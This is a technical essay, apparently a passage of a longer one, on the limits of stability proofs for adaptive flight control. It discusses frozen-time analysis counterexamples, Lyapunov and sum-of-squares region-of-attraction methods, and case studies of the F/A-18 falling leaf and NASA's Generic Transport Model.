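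This matters under disturbances, because the correction that brings the gain back toward k* can weaken as the gain moves further away, until a bounded disturbance outweighs it. Suppose the roll-rate sensor has noise of 0.2 degrees per second (root mean square), too fast for the aircraft to follow. The noise enters both e and p in the adaptation rule, so its mean square pushes k up by 10 × 0.04 = 0.4 per second. With the same 1-degree command, a gain that starts below about 24 still falls to about 1.4. If it starts above about 24, the noise outweighs the correction and the gain climbs.

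A claim of exponential convergence can still be correct for a stated, bounded set of starting states. Jenkins and colleagues leave open whether discrete-time adaptive laws also lack exponential stability in the large.

### The reply from adaptive control's defenders

Researchers in adaptive control have known about most of these problems since at least the 1980s. Annaswamy and Fradkov describe two main responses, which are to rely on persistently exciting commands or to modify the adaptive law. Both are meant to keep every signal bounded, with errors proportional to the disturbances and modelling errors.

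Projection helps against the lags. If it holds k below 5, the gain stays far from 12 and from the 24 at which sensor noise dominates. But the designer has to choose the limit with the lags in mind. In *Stability Overlay for Adaptive Control Laws Applied to Linear Time-Invariant Systems*, Rosa, Shamma and colleagues note that gain limits set too wide can leave the closed loop unstable, while narrow ones can give poor performance. They propose a supervisor that monitors the size of the plant's inputs and outputs and disqualifies gains that fail to reduce it. In their simulation of the Rohrs example, the supervisor settled on stabilising gains after two switches. The guarantee requires at least one permitted gain to stabilise the aircraft, and it does not ensure acceptable motion while the supervisor searches for that gain.

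A saturation-aware law separates the error caused by a wrong gain from the error caused by the aileron reaching its stop. For the roll plant, let δ_c be the commanded aileron angle and δ the actual angle. The computer also solves q′ = −3q + 3(δ − δ_c), starting from q = 0, and adapts the gain with k′ = γ(e − q)p. The difference δ − δ_c then cancels out of the equation for e − q, so the original proof applies to e − q. In the example that drove k to 2,450, the bound of 56 on the gain holds again. The proof bounds k and e − q, but it bounds e only if the designer also shows that q stays bounded. Above 60 degrees per second, q cannot stay bounded because the aileron is still too weak.

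For parameters that keep changing, Chen and Astolfi replace the time-varying target in V with an unknown constant, so the target's rate of change never appears in V′. On the roll plant with no pilot command, 2/3 can replace k*. V′ is then (a − 2)p², the same as for the fixed gain of 2/3, so the roll rate decays to zero however fast a varies between −1 and +1. Their nonlinear example also needs extra feedback, sized to the known range of variation. The method gives an exact return to trim with no limit on how fast the parameters change. It does not give exact tracking here, because under a pilot command the same substitution leaves a term in V′ proportional to the reference roll rate.

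Chen and Astolfi illustrate the advantage of their adaptive design over a fixed robust one with a circuit whose resistor is 50, 100 or 150 ohms and also varies by 10 ohms with temperature. A fixed design centred on 100 ohms must tolerate errors of up to 60 ohms. Their design needs extra feedback only for the 10-ohm variation, because adaptation handles the uncertainty about which resistor is in the circuit.

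### Questions for a reviewer

A reviewer can put these questions to any claimed stability proof for an adaptive control law:

1. Which uncertain terms can the control surfaces cancel, and how large can the others become?
2. What evidence fixes the direction of each control's effect, including at high speed and after damage?
3. How fast may the aircraft's parameters change, and how does that rate affect the error bound?
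4. What is the highest gain the proof permits, and is the closed loop stable at that gain with the actuators, filters and delays included?
5. From which states can the surfaces still recover the aircraft when they are at their limits? Does the claimed region lie inside that set, and what does adaptation do while a surface is at its stop?
6. What update interval does the theorem require, and what interval does the flight computer use?
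7. If there is a network, over what range has someone established its approximation error? Do the reference motion and the error bound together fit within that range?
8. If the proof claims exponential convergence, from which starting states does it hold? What commands does it need, and will ordinary flying supply them?
9. Which numbers in the bound come from measurements, which from simulation, and which did the designer assume?
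10. Which of these premises can the aircraft check in flight, and what happens when one of them fails?

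## Bounding the adapted parameters and the frozen-time error

With two lags in the loop, the roll plant was stable at any constant gain between 1/3 and 12, and projection can keep the adapted gain well inside that range. It is tempting to build a whole safety argument on this:

1. The adapted parameters stay in a known set.
2. The closed loop is stable for every fixed value in the set.
3. Therefore the adapting closed loop is stable.

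Engineers can check the first two steps with ordinary tools, and in their FAA study, Wilkinson and colleagues recommend limits on learned parameters. But the third step does not follow from the other two.

The error lies in frozen-time analysis, which treats a time-varying system's parameters as constant at each instant. Stability at a fixed gain means that the motion would eventually die away if the gain stayed at that value, but an adapting gain may change long before then.

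The argument works when there is only one state. If p′ = (a − 3k)p and a − 3k stays below some fixed negative number, p shrinks at every instant, however k moves. With two or more states, a system that is stable with fixed parameters can still move away from trim for a while before returning. If the parameters keep changing before it returns, one outward motion can follow another, and the state can keep moving away from trim.

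### The Markus-Yamabe example

The standard counterexample, by Markus and Yamabe, has two states and coefficients that vary with time t:

x₁′ = (−1 + 1.5 cos² t) x₁ + (1 − 1.5 sin t cos t) x₂

x₂′ = (−1 − 1.5 sin t cos t) x₁ + (−1 + 1.5 sin² t) x₂

A linear system with constant coefficients is stable when all its eigenvalues have negative real parts. Here the diagonal coefficients always add up to −0.5 and the determinant is always 0.5, so at every instant the eigenvalues are the roots of λ² + 0.5λ + 0.5 = 0, which are −0.25 ± 0.66i. If the coefficients were frozen at any instant, the system would oscillate and decay.

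Yet the equations have the exact solution x₁ = −e^(t/2) cos t, x₂ = e^(t/2) sin t, which grows with time. *An efficient implementation of the Hill-Harmonic Balance method to obtain Floquet exponents* (2017) gives this solution and a second one that decays as e^(−t). Substituting the growing solution into the right-hand side of the first equation gives e^(t/2)(sin t − 0.5 cos t), which is the derivative of x₁. Its distance from the origin is e^(t/2), which doubles every 1.4 units of time. Solutions from almost any starting state include a multiple of this one, so they grow too.

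Josić and Rosenbaum explain the growth in *Unstable Solutions of Non-Autonomous Linear Differential Equations*. At t = 0, a state at x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 moves outward and turns clockwise. If the coefficients were frozen, the turn would soon take the state into a region where the motion is inward. In the Markus-Yamabe system, the pattern of outward and inward directions turns clockwise at the same rate as the state, so the state always stays in the outward direction. In axes that turn with the pattern, the coefficients are constant and the eigenvalues are 0.5 and −1.

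Their formula also covers other rotation speeds. The system is unstable when the pattern turns clockwise at between 0.29 and 1.71 radians per unit of time, and stable when it turns clockwise more slowly or faster than that. The frozen eigenvalues are the same at every speed, so they cannot be used to tell which speeds cause instability.

The effect does not depend on oscillation. Josić and Rosenbaum describe an example by Vinograd with constant eigenvalues of −1 and −10 and a solution that grows as e^(2t). They also describe one by Wu in which one frozen eigenvalue is always +2, yet every solution decays.

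### Pumping the roll-rate plant

The roll plant can show the same behaviour once the actuator adds a second state. For the rest of these calculations, let the aircraft be undamaged, with a = −1 and a single actuator lag of 50 milliseconds:

p′ = −p + 3δ

δ′ = −20(δ + kp)

For constant k, the characteristic polynomial is s² + 21s + 20 + 60k, so the loop is stable for every k ≥ 0. Suppose instead that k is 30 while the roll rate p is returning to zero and 0 while p is moving away from zero. The high gain drives p back hard, and the aileron is still deflected when p reaches zero, so p overshoots. The gain is then zero, so no feedback opposes the overshoot. Each swing to one side is about 15% larger than the last, and the amplitude doubles roughly once a second.

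A projection with limits at 0 and 30 would allow every value this gain takes. The three-step argument does not rule out this switching pattern, although nobody would sensibly design an adaptive law to produce it.

### A swing and a jigsaw

Hodel, Whorton and Zhu use two mechanical examples to warn aerospace engineers about frozen-time analysis in *Stability Metrics for Simulation and Flight-Software Assessment and Monitoring of Adaptive Control*.

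Their first example is a playground swing, which they modelled as a damped pendulum about 3 metres long whose length changes by up to 20 centimetres either way as the rider pumps. They froze the length at ten values and found a stable system each time, with phase margins between 9.8 and 13.8 degrees. The phase margin is the extra delay a loop can take before it becomes unstable, measured in degrees of one oscillation. When the length followed the rider's pumping, the simulated swing swung higher and higher for 50 seconds.

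Flight control designers usually want a phase margin of about 45 degrees, so they would already have been uneasy about this swing. Hodel and colleagues also point out that the correct equation for a pendulum of changing length L contains a damping term proportional to L′/L, which the frozen model omits because L′ is zero when the length is fixed. While the rider is shortening the pendulum, this term adds energy to the motion, and with their numbers it outweighs the real damping once the length shrinks faster than about 17 centimetres per second. Someone could therefore argue that the missing term is to blame rather than the freezing, and that a frozen-time analysis of the correct equation might have predicted the instability. The Markus-Yamabe and roll-rate examples avoid this objection because their frozen equations omit no terms.

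Hodel and colleagues respond with the example of an inverted pendulum mounted on a jigsaw that makes 3,000 strokes a minute. They froze the base acceleration at ten values, and the system was unstable at five of them, in some cases violently. The simulated pendulum nevertheless settled upright. Here the frozen-time test rejects a stable system, which is a drawback for a designer but much less dangerous than accepting an unstable one.

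### Slow variation

Frozen-time analysis is valid if the parameters change slowly enough. Desoer (1969), in *Slowly varying system ẋ = A(t)x*, credits this result to Rosenbrock and adds explicit bounds. The proof slightly modifies the usual Lyapunov argument.

For each fixed value of the parameter, the engineer finds a matrix P for which V = xᵀPx falls at the rate |x|². Such a P always exists when the frozen system is stable. If the parameter moves, P moves with it, and

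V′ = −|x|² + xᵀP′x

Frozen-time analysis ignores the second term. V still falls as long as the norm of P′ stays below 1, so the parameter may change at any rate below the reciprocal of the largest norm of P's derivative with respect to the parameter. *The impact of high frequency-based stability on the onset of action potentials* (2024), a paper about models of nerve cells, states the bound in this form.

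On the Markus-Yamabe system, the bound allows the pattern to turn at up to 0.16 radians per unit of time, while the true limit is 0.29. On the roll plant, it allows any nonnegative gain to rise or fall by up to 0.68 per second.

Frozen-time eigenvalues can also establish instability. *Instability of slowly varying systems* (1972) proves that solutions grow without limit if the frozen system always has an eigenvalue with a positive real part, all the eigenvalues stay clear of the imaginary axis, and the coefficients change slowly enough.

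A limit on the gain's instantaneous rate of change would rule out an adaptive law that moves its gain quickly for a moment and then hardly at all. *Unified stability criteria for perturbed LTV systems with unstable instantaneous dynamics* (Liu, 2021) instead limits the total change over any stretch of time. This allows occasional jumps and short periods in which the frozen system is unstable, provided the rest of the motion compensates for them. *Robustness of Uncertain Switching Nonlinear Feedback Systems against Large Time-Variation* (Sung, Patil and Safonov, 2020) limits the average rate of change over a window of time steps, for controllers that switch between candidate laws and may briefly pick a bad one.

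Liu's condition is more general, but he admits that it can be conservative. His worked example passes narrowly, with 1.474 against a permitted 1.495. For the Markus-Yamabe system, even with exact bounds on P, his theorem allows a turning speed of only about 0.001, some three hundred times below the true limit. A certifier could trust a pass but would learn very little about the aircraft from a failure.

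### One Lyapunov function for the whole set

The term xᵀP′x disappears if the same P works for every parameter value in the set. The parameters can then change at any speed, or jump. Lecture notes from the University of Notre Dame, *Lyapunov Stability of Linear Time-varying Systems*, give the example x₁′ = −x₁ + αx₂, x₂′ = −αx₁ − x₂, where V = (x₁² + x₂²)/2 satisfies V′ = −2V however α varies. *Further Results on Lyapunov Functions for Slowly Time-Varying Systems* extends the analysis to nonlinear systems. If V does not depend on the frozen parameter, stability holds at any speed of variation. Otherwise, the proof covers only slow enough variation.

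For the roll plant, try V = p² + cδ², where c is a positive number still to be chosen. Then

V′ = −2p² + (6 − 40ck)pδ − 40cδ²

This is negative for every state except trim if (6 − 40ck)² < 320c. With c = 0.12, the condition holds for every k between 0 and 2.5. So if projection keeps the gain in that range, the roll decays no matter how the gain varies.

No function of this form covers all gains from 0 to 5, although every fixed gain in that range is stable. At k = 0 the condition requires c to be above 0.1125, and with any such c only gains below 2.67 can satisfy it.

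This V fails because of its form, not because of the aircraft. Adding a term in pδ gives V = p² + 0.1pδ + 0.06δ², which covers gains from 0 to 5. The best quadratic V covers gains up to about 10. No V of any form can cover 0 to 30, because the pumping pattern makes the roll grow. The closed loop stops being safe under arbitrary gain variation at some upper limit between about 10 and 30, but quadratic functions cannot locate that limit.

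This kind of proof is attractive to a certifier because it does not depend on the adaptation rule. The rule could be badly tuned or contain a coding error, and the conclusion would still hold as long as k stayed within its limits and the rest of the model was right. The check is also short because V′ depends linearly on k, so only the two ends of the range need testing. With several parameters that enter V′ separately and linearly, only the corners of the set need testing, though a law with 21 adapted parameters has about two million corners.

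The more serious limitation arises when the aircraft itself is uncertain. Suppose damage may raise a to +1. One V now has to cover every combination of a and k. It cannot cover a set that contains k = 0, because an aircraft with a = +1 and no feedback is unstable. If some V does cover every combination, any single gain in the set, held constant, would keep every version of the aircraft stable. The method can therefore prove stability only if the aircraft does not need adaptation to be stable, though adaptation might still improve the response.

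### Lyapunov functions that change with the gain

A compromise is to let V depend on the parameter while limiting how fast the parameter may change. Engineers do this in linear parameter-varying analysis, which treats the closed loop as a linear system whose coefficients depend on parameters with known ranges and rate limits. Unlike in the basic slow-variation theorem, the designer can choose how V depends on the parameters, and a good choice can allow much faster parameter changes.

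For the roll plant, a suitable function is

V = p² + 0.15δ²/(k + 2/3)

A higher gain gives δ less weight. When k rises, that weight shrinks and V gets an extra push downward. When k falls, the weight grows and works against the proof. Carrying out the differentiation shows that V falls as long as

k′ > −13.3 − 40k

So the gain may lie anywhere between 0 and 5, or between 0 and 30, and may rise arbitrarily fast, provided it never falls faster than about 13 per second. The pumping pattern breaks this condition each time it drops the gain from 30 to 0. The slow-variation theorem, with its automatic choice of P, allowed only 0.68 per second.

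Finding such a function by hand is practical for two states and one gain. For a real aircraft, an engineer usually fixes the form of P and has a computer search for its coefficients, checking the condition at the highest and lowest permitted rates over a grid of parameter values. This check doesn't prove that the condition holds between grid points without a further argument, and the grid grows quickly with the number of parameters. Ten values for each of five parameters make 100,000 points, with 32 combinations of extreme rates at each.

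### Why gain scheduling works, and what fast adaptation loses

Gain-scheduled aircraft have flown safely for decades, and their designers rely heavily on frozen-time analysis. Hodel and colleagues acknowledge that this record might make the counterexamples seem unimportant in practice. They attribute most of the success to slow variation.

The schedule usually depends on airspeed and height, which change slowly because of the aircraft's mass and limited thrust. Suppose the table lowers k from 2.5 to 1 as the aircraft accelerates over 30 seconds. The gain then changes by 0.05 per second, far below the 0.68 that the slow-variation theorem allows, while the roll settles within a second or two. The protection is weaker if the table uses angle of attack, which can change as fast as the motion that the controller regulates. Hodel and colleagues expect demands for agility and quick transitions between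 flight conditions to strain frozen-time methods.

An adaptive gain responds to the tracking error, so it has no such separation by default. With the earlier rule k′ = 10ep, a roll rate of 20 degrees per second and an error of −1 make k fall at 200 per second. At k = 1, the gain-dependent function above allows k to fall at only 53 per second. The rate k′ also depends on e and p, which a stability proof is supposed to bound, so an engineer who assumes a limit on k′ because the motion stays small is close to assuming the conclusion.

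One remedy is to adapt more slowly. With γ = 0.03 instead of 10, the same motion changes k at 0.6 per second, just inside the slow-variation limit. But the tracking-error bound from projection contains the term 12K²/γ, so with K = 5 the bound rises from 5.6 to about 100 degrees per second. This bound is pessimistic and was derived for the roll plant without a lag, but it illustrates the tradeoff in slow adaptation, which makes frozen-time analysis trustworthy but leaves the aircraft with the wrong gain for longer after damage.

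The software could instead cap the rate of change of k directly, which enforces the limit for any values of e and p. However, the adaptive Lyapunov proof doesn't apply while the cap is active, because the change in k no longer cancels the unknown term in V′. The designer could still use the gain-dependent V to prove that rolls die away, but would need a new proof for tracking the reference model.

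Hodel and colleagues suggest estimating during flight how fast the tracking error is growing or shrinking over a moving window. In simulation, a frequency-based version of this method correctly identified the swing as unstable and the pendulum as stable. They caution that a shrinking error cannot prove that the aircraft is stable, because a motion that the current flight has not excited would not appear in the measurement.

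### Adapting to parameters that keep changing

The aircraft's parameters may change at the same time as the controller's. If the aircraft's parameters change at a bounded rate, projection keeps the error bounded, as it did on the roll plant. Chen and Astolfi point out that the standard proofs that the error goes to zero also need the total change over all time to be finite, so that the parameters eventually settle. Their own method replaces the changing parameter in V with a constant, which avoids this requirement much as a common Lyapunov function does.

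Bartos, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Stability of Certainty-Equivalent Adaptive LQR for Linear Systems with Unknown Time-Varying Parameters*, use the gain-dependent approach in discrete time. At each step their controller compares the measured state with its prediction, corrects its parameter estimates, and projects them back into a known set. It then computes the feedback gain that would be optimal if those estimates were exact and never changed. The proof has to show that this frozen-time design keeps the system stable.

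The Lyapunov function contains a term xᵀPx in which P changes with the current estimate. The proof limits this change by using the fact that the estimate can move in one step by at most √μ times the size of the prediction error plus the disturbance, where μ is the estimator's step size. The gain can therefore change quickly only when predictions are poor, and a second term in the Lyapunov function, which measures the estimation error, compensates for these changes. The proof does not need to assume a separate limit on the adaptation rate.

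The theorem requires a stabilising gain for each possible aircraft, but not a single gain that stabilises them all, which is an advantage over a common Lyapunov function. However, the set of possible parameters and the step size must both be small enough, and the theorem gives no figure for either. Under these conditions, the state stays bounded when the disturbances are bounded. A second bound limits the sum of the squared states in terms of the initial errors, the disturbances and the total change in the true parameters. If the parameters never settle, that total change grows without limit and the second bound no longer implies a return to trim. Bartos and colleagues tested the controller on a simulated quadrotor moving in a vertical plane. To use the theorem on a damaged aircraft, an engineer would first have to work out how small the parameter set must be, and then show that the damaged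 aircraft's parameters stay inside it.

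## Sum-of-squares estimates of the safe region

Most of the Lyapunov functions so far came from hand calculation on systems with one or two states. A real aircraft has more states, so a computer has to search for V. Its aerodynamics are also nonlinear, so the closed loop may return to a stable trim point only from nearby states. The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which it does return. If this region is small, a gust can push the aircraft out of it. Sum-of-squares (SOS) programming is a way to search for a V that proves a stated region safe.

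### Level sets

Suppose that under some fixed control law the roll rate follows

x′ = −x + x³

where x is the roll rate as a fraction of a critical value. The cubic term represents the descending wing losing lift. A roll that starts at x = 0.9 dies away, and one that starts at 1.1 grows. An engineer who linearises the equation drops the cubic term and predicts recovery from any roll rate.

With V = x², V′ = −2x² + 2x⁴, which is negative whenever x is between −1 and 1 and not zero.

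When there are several state variables, V may be falling at the starting state but rise later in the motion. The proof therefore uses a level set, which contains all the states with V ≤ c for some number c. If V′ is negative throughout the set except at trim, no motion can leave the set, since V would have to rise above c. If the set is also bounded, every motion that starts in it goes to trim, so the set lies inside the region of attraction. It may be much smaller than the true region, but for the given model it contains no unsafe starting states.

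### Turning containment into one polynomial

The computer has to show that V′ is negative at every state in the level set, and checking sample points cannot do that. Instead it looks for a second polynomial s, called a multiplier, that is never negative and for which

−V′ − s(c − V)

is never negative either. Inside the level set, c − V is zero or positive, so −V′ must be at least s(c − V), which is at least zero. Outside the level set, c − V is negative, so V′ may be positive there without breaking the condition.

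For the cubic roll equation, setting c = 1 and s = 2x² turns the expression into 2x² − 2x⁴ − 2x²(1 − x²), which is zero, so V never rises while |x| ≤ 1. At |x| = 1 the roll neither grows nor decays. For any c below 1, the same multiplier leaves 2(1 − c)x², which proves that V strictly decreases. The certificate therefore covers the whole region of attraction, which seldom happens in larger problems.

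### From squares to a semidefinite program

The remaining step is to prove that a polynomial is never negative. *Computing Invariant Reachable Sets through Sum-of-Squares Programming*, from 2026, notes that this is NP-hard for degree four and above, so no known method is fast in every case. It is easier to test whether the polynomial is a sum of squares of other polynomials, since such a sum cannot be negative. Seiler, Balas and Packard, in *Assessment of aircraft flight controllers using nonlinear robustness analysis techniques*, give the example x² − 4xy + 7y², which equals (x − 2y)² + 3y².

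A computer finds the squares by writing the polynomial as zᵀQz, where z lists products of the variables and Q is a symmetric matrix. Many Qs may give the same polynomial, and it is a sum of squares exactly when at least one of them is positive semidefinite, meaning that it has no negative eigenvalues. For x⁴ − 2x² + 1 with z = (1, x, x²), the diagonal matrix with entries 1, −2 and 1 gives the right polynomial but has a negative eigenvalue, −2. Because x² is also 1 times x², the computer can replace the −2 with 0 and put −1 in the top-right and bottom-left corners. The new matrix is positive semidefinite and corresponds to (x² − 1)².

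Searching for such a Q is a semidefinite program, an optimisation over matrices with linear conditions on their entries, for which good solvers exist. The search can also include unknown coefficients of V or s, as long as they enter linearly.

Some polynomials are never negative but are not sums of squares. *Computing Invariant Reachable Sets through Sum-of-Squares Programming* (2026) gives Motzkin's example, x⁴y² + x²y⁴ − 3x²y² + 1. So the aircraft may still be safe if the search fails, and a different V, a higher degree or a smaller region might have worked.

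### The V-s iteration

When both V and s are unknown, their product sV makes the condition nonlinear, so a semidefinite solver cannot handle it directly. The usual remedy, the V-s iteration, holds one fixed while solving for the other.

The analyst also chooses an ellipsoid p(x) ≤ β around the trim point. Its shape reflects how far each state is likely to stray, and its size β gives a single number to report. The iteration begins with the quadratic V of the linearised aircraft and then repeats three steps:

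1. Hold V fixed. Find the largest c, with a multiplier s₂, for which −V′ − s₂(c − V) passes the SOS test with a tiny margin to spare.
2. Hold V and c fixed. Find the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the level set, using a second multiplier s₁ to prove that it fits.
3. Hold c, β and both multipliers fixed. Find a new V that satisfies all the conditions, including being positive away from trim.

The analyst stops when β no longer grows. The third step has no objective to maximise, so the solver could return the old V. In practice it usually returns a V that satisfies the conditions by a wider margin, so c and β can grow in the next round. Seiler and colleagues say that a formal theory of why this works is still an open question.

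The iteration may stop well short of the best V. That affects only the size of the certified region, because anyone can check the final polynomials without knowing how the computer found them.

### The F/A-18 and the falling leaf

From the early 1980s, the F/A-18 Hornet, a US Navy fighter, suffered from an out-of-control motion called the falling leaf. Seiler and colleagues describe the aircraft rolling and yawing back and forth together, with roll rates of up to 120 degrees per second, yaw rates of up to 50, and large swings in angle of attack and in sideslip, the angle at which the air meets the aircraft from the side. The motion caused the loss of several aircraft. The usual validation of the original control law, which included linear analysis at many trim points and Monte Carlo simulation, had not revealed the problem. In 2001 the Navy's aviation command and Boeing revised the law, adding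 feedback of sideslip and its rate of change. Aggressive flight tests showed that the new law suppressed the falling leaf.

Chakraborty, Seiler and Balas compared the original and revised F/A-18 control laws in *Susceptibility of F/A-18 Flight Control Laws to the Falling Leaf Mode*. The two laws have similar classical gain and phase margins. The revised law did better under more advanced linear analysis, but linear models cannot reproduce the falling leaf, which is a nonlinear motion. Because an accurate nonlinear simulation can reproduce it, they attribute the failure to predict it to the analysis tools rather than the aerodynamic data.

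They studied a turn at 35 degrees of bank and 350 feet per second, with an angle of attack of about 20 degrees. They held speed, pitch angle and heading constant, which left six aircraft states, and the control law added a seventh. Sum-of-squares programming needs polynomial equations, so they fitted a cubic model to each closed loop.

The ellipsoid scales each state by a typical range, such as 10 degrees of sideslip, 25 degrees of angle of attack and 35 degrees per second of roll rate. It extends to these values at β = 1 and twice as far at β = 4.

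Simulations of the cubic models gave an upper bound on the size of the largest safe ellipsoid, because an ellipsoid is unsafe if a simulation started from any state in it diverges. The simulations started from random states on the surface of a large ellipsoid, which was shrunk slightly each time one diverged. Each control law was tested with 2 million simulations.

| Bound on β | Original law | Revised law |
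|---|---|---|
| Certified, V from the linearised model | 0.0051 | 0.0082 |
| Certified, quadratic V after iteration | 0.892 | 3.719 |
| Certified, quartic V after iteration | 2.006 | 4.299 |
| Smallest ellipsoid with a diverging start | 2.298 | 5.895 |

The largest safe ellipsoid therefore has a β between 2.006 and 2.298 for the original law and between 4.299 and 5.895 for the revised one. Lengths grow with the square root of β, so the ellipsoid at the upper bound is longer in every direction than the one at the lower bound, by about 7% for the original law and 17% for the revised one. The ranges don't overlap, so the revised law has the larger safe ellipsoid in the cubic models. Its certified ellipsoid has about 14 times the volume of the original law's.

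With the other states at trim, the V from the linearised model certifies the original law only within 1.8 degrees of the trim angle of attack, while the quartic V found by the search reaches 35 degrees. The quartic calculations took seven to eight hours per law, and the quadratic ones about seven minutes.

Seiler and colleagues repeated the comparison in a turn at 60 degrees of bank, with a different scaling, and the revised law again did better. But both analyses were done in hindsight, when the analysts knew which motion to look for and had a better law to compare with. An engineer who had calculated 2.006 for the original law before it flew would have had no obvious threshold for judging that number.

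### The certificate covers the polynomial, not the aircraft

Chakraborty and colleagues tested the cubic fit at 30,000 random points in each ellipsoid, using the ellipsoid sizes from the simulations. The error in the predicted rates of change was below 10% at 88% of the points for the original law and at about 90% for the revised one. They give no limit on the error at the other points. The test compared the cubic with a nonlinear model that also had seven states, so it did not measure the effect of holding speed, pitch angle and heading constant. In simulations, the cubic mostly agreed with the nine-state model, although their angles of attack drifted apart after large disturbances. Chakraborty and colleagues call both checks heuristic and say that measuring such errors rigorously is an open problem.

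With seven states, even an error below 10% at every point would not guarantee that the motion stays inside the level set, because the motion may run almost parallel to the set's surface. A 10% error can turn its direction by nearly 6 degrees, which is enough to send it outward if it was crossing inward at a shallower angle. The same bound would be enough for the one-state roll equation, where an error that small cannot reverse the direction of motion.

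Another concern is that the cubic was fitted only within 25 degrees of the trim angle of attack, but the certified ellipsoids reach about 35 and 52 degrees from it. The starting points of the diverging trajectories also seem to lie outside the fitted range. Their stated sizes match the listed numbers only if the second number for each is the angle of attack, which would put them 34 and 54 degrees from trim.

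The model also leaves out the actuators and does not limit how far the control surfaces can move. At the edge of the original law's certified ellipsoid, the roll rate is about 50 degrees per second and the law commands about 40 degrees of aileron, which the cubic model applies in full.

An engineer could allow for model error by requiring V to fall for every error up to a known limit. Suppose the roll equation may be wrong by up to 0.1|x|. Then V′ is at most −1.8x² + 2x⁴, and the certified region shrinks from |x| < 1 to about |x| < 0.95. The error limit must hold throughout the region, and the percentage of sampled points that satisfy it does not establish this.

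### NASA's Generic Transport Model

NASA's Generic Transport Model (GTM), a remotely piloted 5.5% scale model of an airliner, is a common test case. In *Nonlinear Region of Attraction Analysis for Flight Control Verification and Validation* (2010), Chakraborty, Seiler and Balas replaced the GTM's aerodynamic tables with polynomials and analysed four states in level flight at 45 metres per second, with a simple pitch-rate feedback law. The largest safe ellipsoid had a β between 3.36 and 3.76.

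These bounds are close together, but the ellipsoid extends well beyond the range of the model. The ellipsoid covers speeds from about 8 to 82 metres per second, while the polynomials are valid from 30 to 60. The paper gives an angle of attack of 30 degrees with a pitch rate of 20 degrees per second as an example of a state from which the aircraft would recover, but it also says that the polynomials miss important features of the lift and pitching-moment data at angles of attack between 15 and 40 degrees.

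A single low-degree polynomial fits aerodynamic data poorly on both sides of the stall, so piecewise-polynomial models use one polynomial below a boundary and another above it. The proof must then cover each piece. *Sum-of-squares Flight Control Synthesis for Deep-stall Recovery* uses such a model for deep stall, a condition at very high angle of attack from which an aircraft may be hard to recover. It analyses conventional controllers and designs polynomial control laws to enlarge the region of attraction.

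Another limitation is that a single ellipsoid centred on trim stops growing when it meets an unstable state in one direction, even if there is plenty of safe space in others. *Enhanced Estimation of Region of Attraction Using Union Theorem in Sum-of-Squares Optimization* (2024) places several ellipsoids at different centres and searches for one Lyapunov level set that contains them all. On a two-state model of the GTM's pitching motion, its estimate covered almost all of the stable region found in simulation.

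The calculation took 16 minutes, against 2 hours 22 minutes for 3,550 simulations. At 2.4 seconds each, the simulations were slow for a two-state model, so the comparison is weak evidence of which method is faster. The estimate again extended beyond the model's limits on angle of attack and pitch rate, though the analyst could add those limits to the optimisation. The model also includes a cubic damping term, which Chakraborty and colleagues had added for illustration because it shrinks the region of attraction without changing the linearised model, as the x³ term does in the roll equation.

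### Rounding errors

Semidefinite solvers use floating-point arithmetic, so a matrix that should have no negative eigenvalues may have a slightly negative one. *Synthesizing Invariants for Polynomial Programs by Semidefinite Programming* (2023) gives typical solver accuracy as around 10⁻⁸ but cautions that this is not guaranteed for SOS problems. A solver's output is therefore only a candidate proof, even though SOS programming is sound in exact arithmetic.

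In the cubic roll equation, the polynomial left over at c = 1 is exactly zero, so the slightest rounding error could make it negative. With c = 0.99 and s = 2.01x², about 0.01x² + 0.01x⁴ is left over, which leaves some margin for rounding error. The V-s iteration makes c and β as large as it can, so it tends to end where this margin is smallest. An engineer can reduce both slightly before checking the proof.

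The check can be exact. In the 2023 work, the computer converts the solver's decimals to fractions, such as 0.41667 to 5/12, and tests the result with symbolic algebra. *Certification of Bounds of Non-linear Functions* (2013) goes further and passes exact fractions to Coq, a program that checks formal proofs. The conversion fails when the problem leaves no room for rounding error. *Synthesizing Invariant Clusters for Polynomial Programs by Semidefinite Programming* (2019) lists two alternatives: bounding the solver's error in advance, and solving in unlimited precision, which is practical only for small problems.

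The F/A-18 study describes no exact check. Its ranking of the two laws would probably survive one, since 4.299 is far above 2.298.

In *Nonlinear Trajectory-Based Region of Attraction Estimation for Aircraft Dynamics Analysis*, Lai, Cunis and Burlion (2021) fitted a Lyapunov function to 8,565 simulated flights of a piecewise-polynomial GTM model. The solver could not satisfy all the constraints and returned a matrix with an eigenvalue of −0.000046, so the polynomial was not a sum of squares. The estimated region wrongly included 261 of the 7,225 starting states known to diverge. Repairing the matrix would not have made the estimate a proof, because the method never checks that the Lyapunov function decreases at states between the simulated flights.

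### Adapted gains as states

SOS analysis can deal with an adaptive law by treating each adapted gain as another state. The gains then move according to their own equations, so the proof does not freeze them. The roll plant with the sigma modification is simple enough to do by hand. With a = −1 and no pilot command,

p′ = −(1 + 3k)p

k′ = 10p² − k

With V = p²/2 + 0.15k², the terms in kp² cancel, leaving −V′ = p² + 0.3k², which is a sum of squares. Both the roll rate and the gain therefore return to zero from every starting state. No such V exists for a = +1, because that closed loop settles into a steady roll instead of returning to trim.

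Li and colleagues applied the same idea to their wing-rock law at an angle of attack of 25 degrees. The system had seven states: the roll angle, the roll rate and five adapted gains. When they added a measurement error proportional to the square of the roll rate, the law still suppressed wing rock after small disturbances in simulation, but the motion diverged after a large one.

Li and colleagues then estimated the region of attraction for different settings of the law. Faster adaptation hardly changed the certified range of roll angles and roll rates, but it widened the certified range of gains. A stronger leak enlarged the region slightly. They take these results to mean that faster adaptation makes the closed loop more robust.

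That conclusion needs caution because the analysis fixed a quadratic V in advance and searched only for its largest level set, instead of using the V-s iteration. On the F/A-18, a V fixed in advance gave bounds hundreds of times too small. A change in such a loose bound may reflect the choice of V more than the aircraft's behaviour. For example, a V that divides the gain terms by the adaptation rate, as the roll plant's did, automatically admits larger gains when the rate goes up. The model also has no actuator lag, which made high gains dangerous on the roll plant.

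The results apply to an aircraft returning to trim with no pilot command. A changing command would need a different analysis, such as a bound on the states the aircraft can reach under a limited input.

### How large a problem can be

In the F/A-18 study, Chakraborty and colleagues put the practical limit at about seven to ten states, with polynomial models of degree three to five. The limit comes from the size of the matrix Q, which has one row for every product of variables up to half the polynomial's degree. For a cubic model with seven states, Q needs up to 120 rows if V is quartic and up to 330 if V has degree six. Seiler and colleagues considered 495 rows at or near the limit of the solvers they had.

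Matrix size seriously restricts sum-of-squares analysis of neural adaptive laws. The roll-rate law with twenty extra weights would have 22 states even without a separate reference model, and the same polynomial degrees would give a matrix with 2,300 rows. An engineer can reduce the matrix size by exploiting structure in the equations, but each weight still adds a state.

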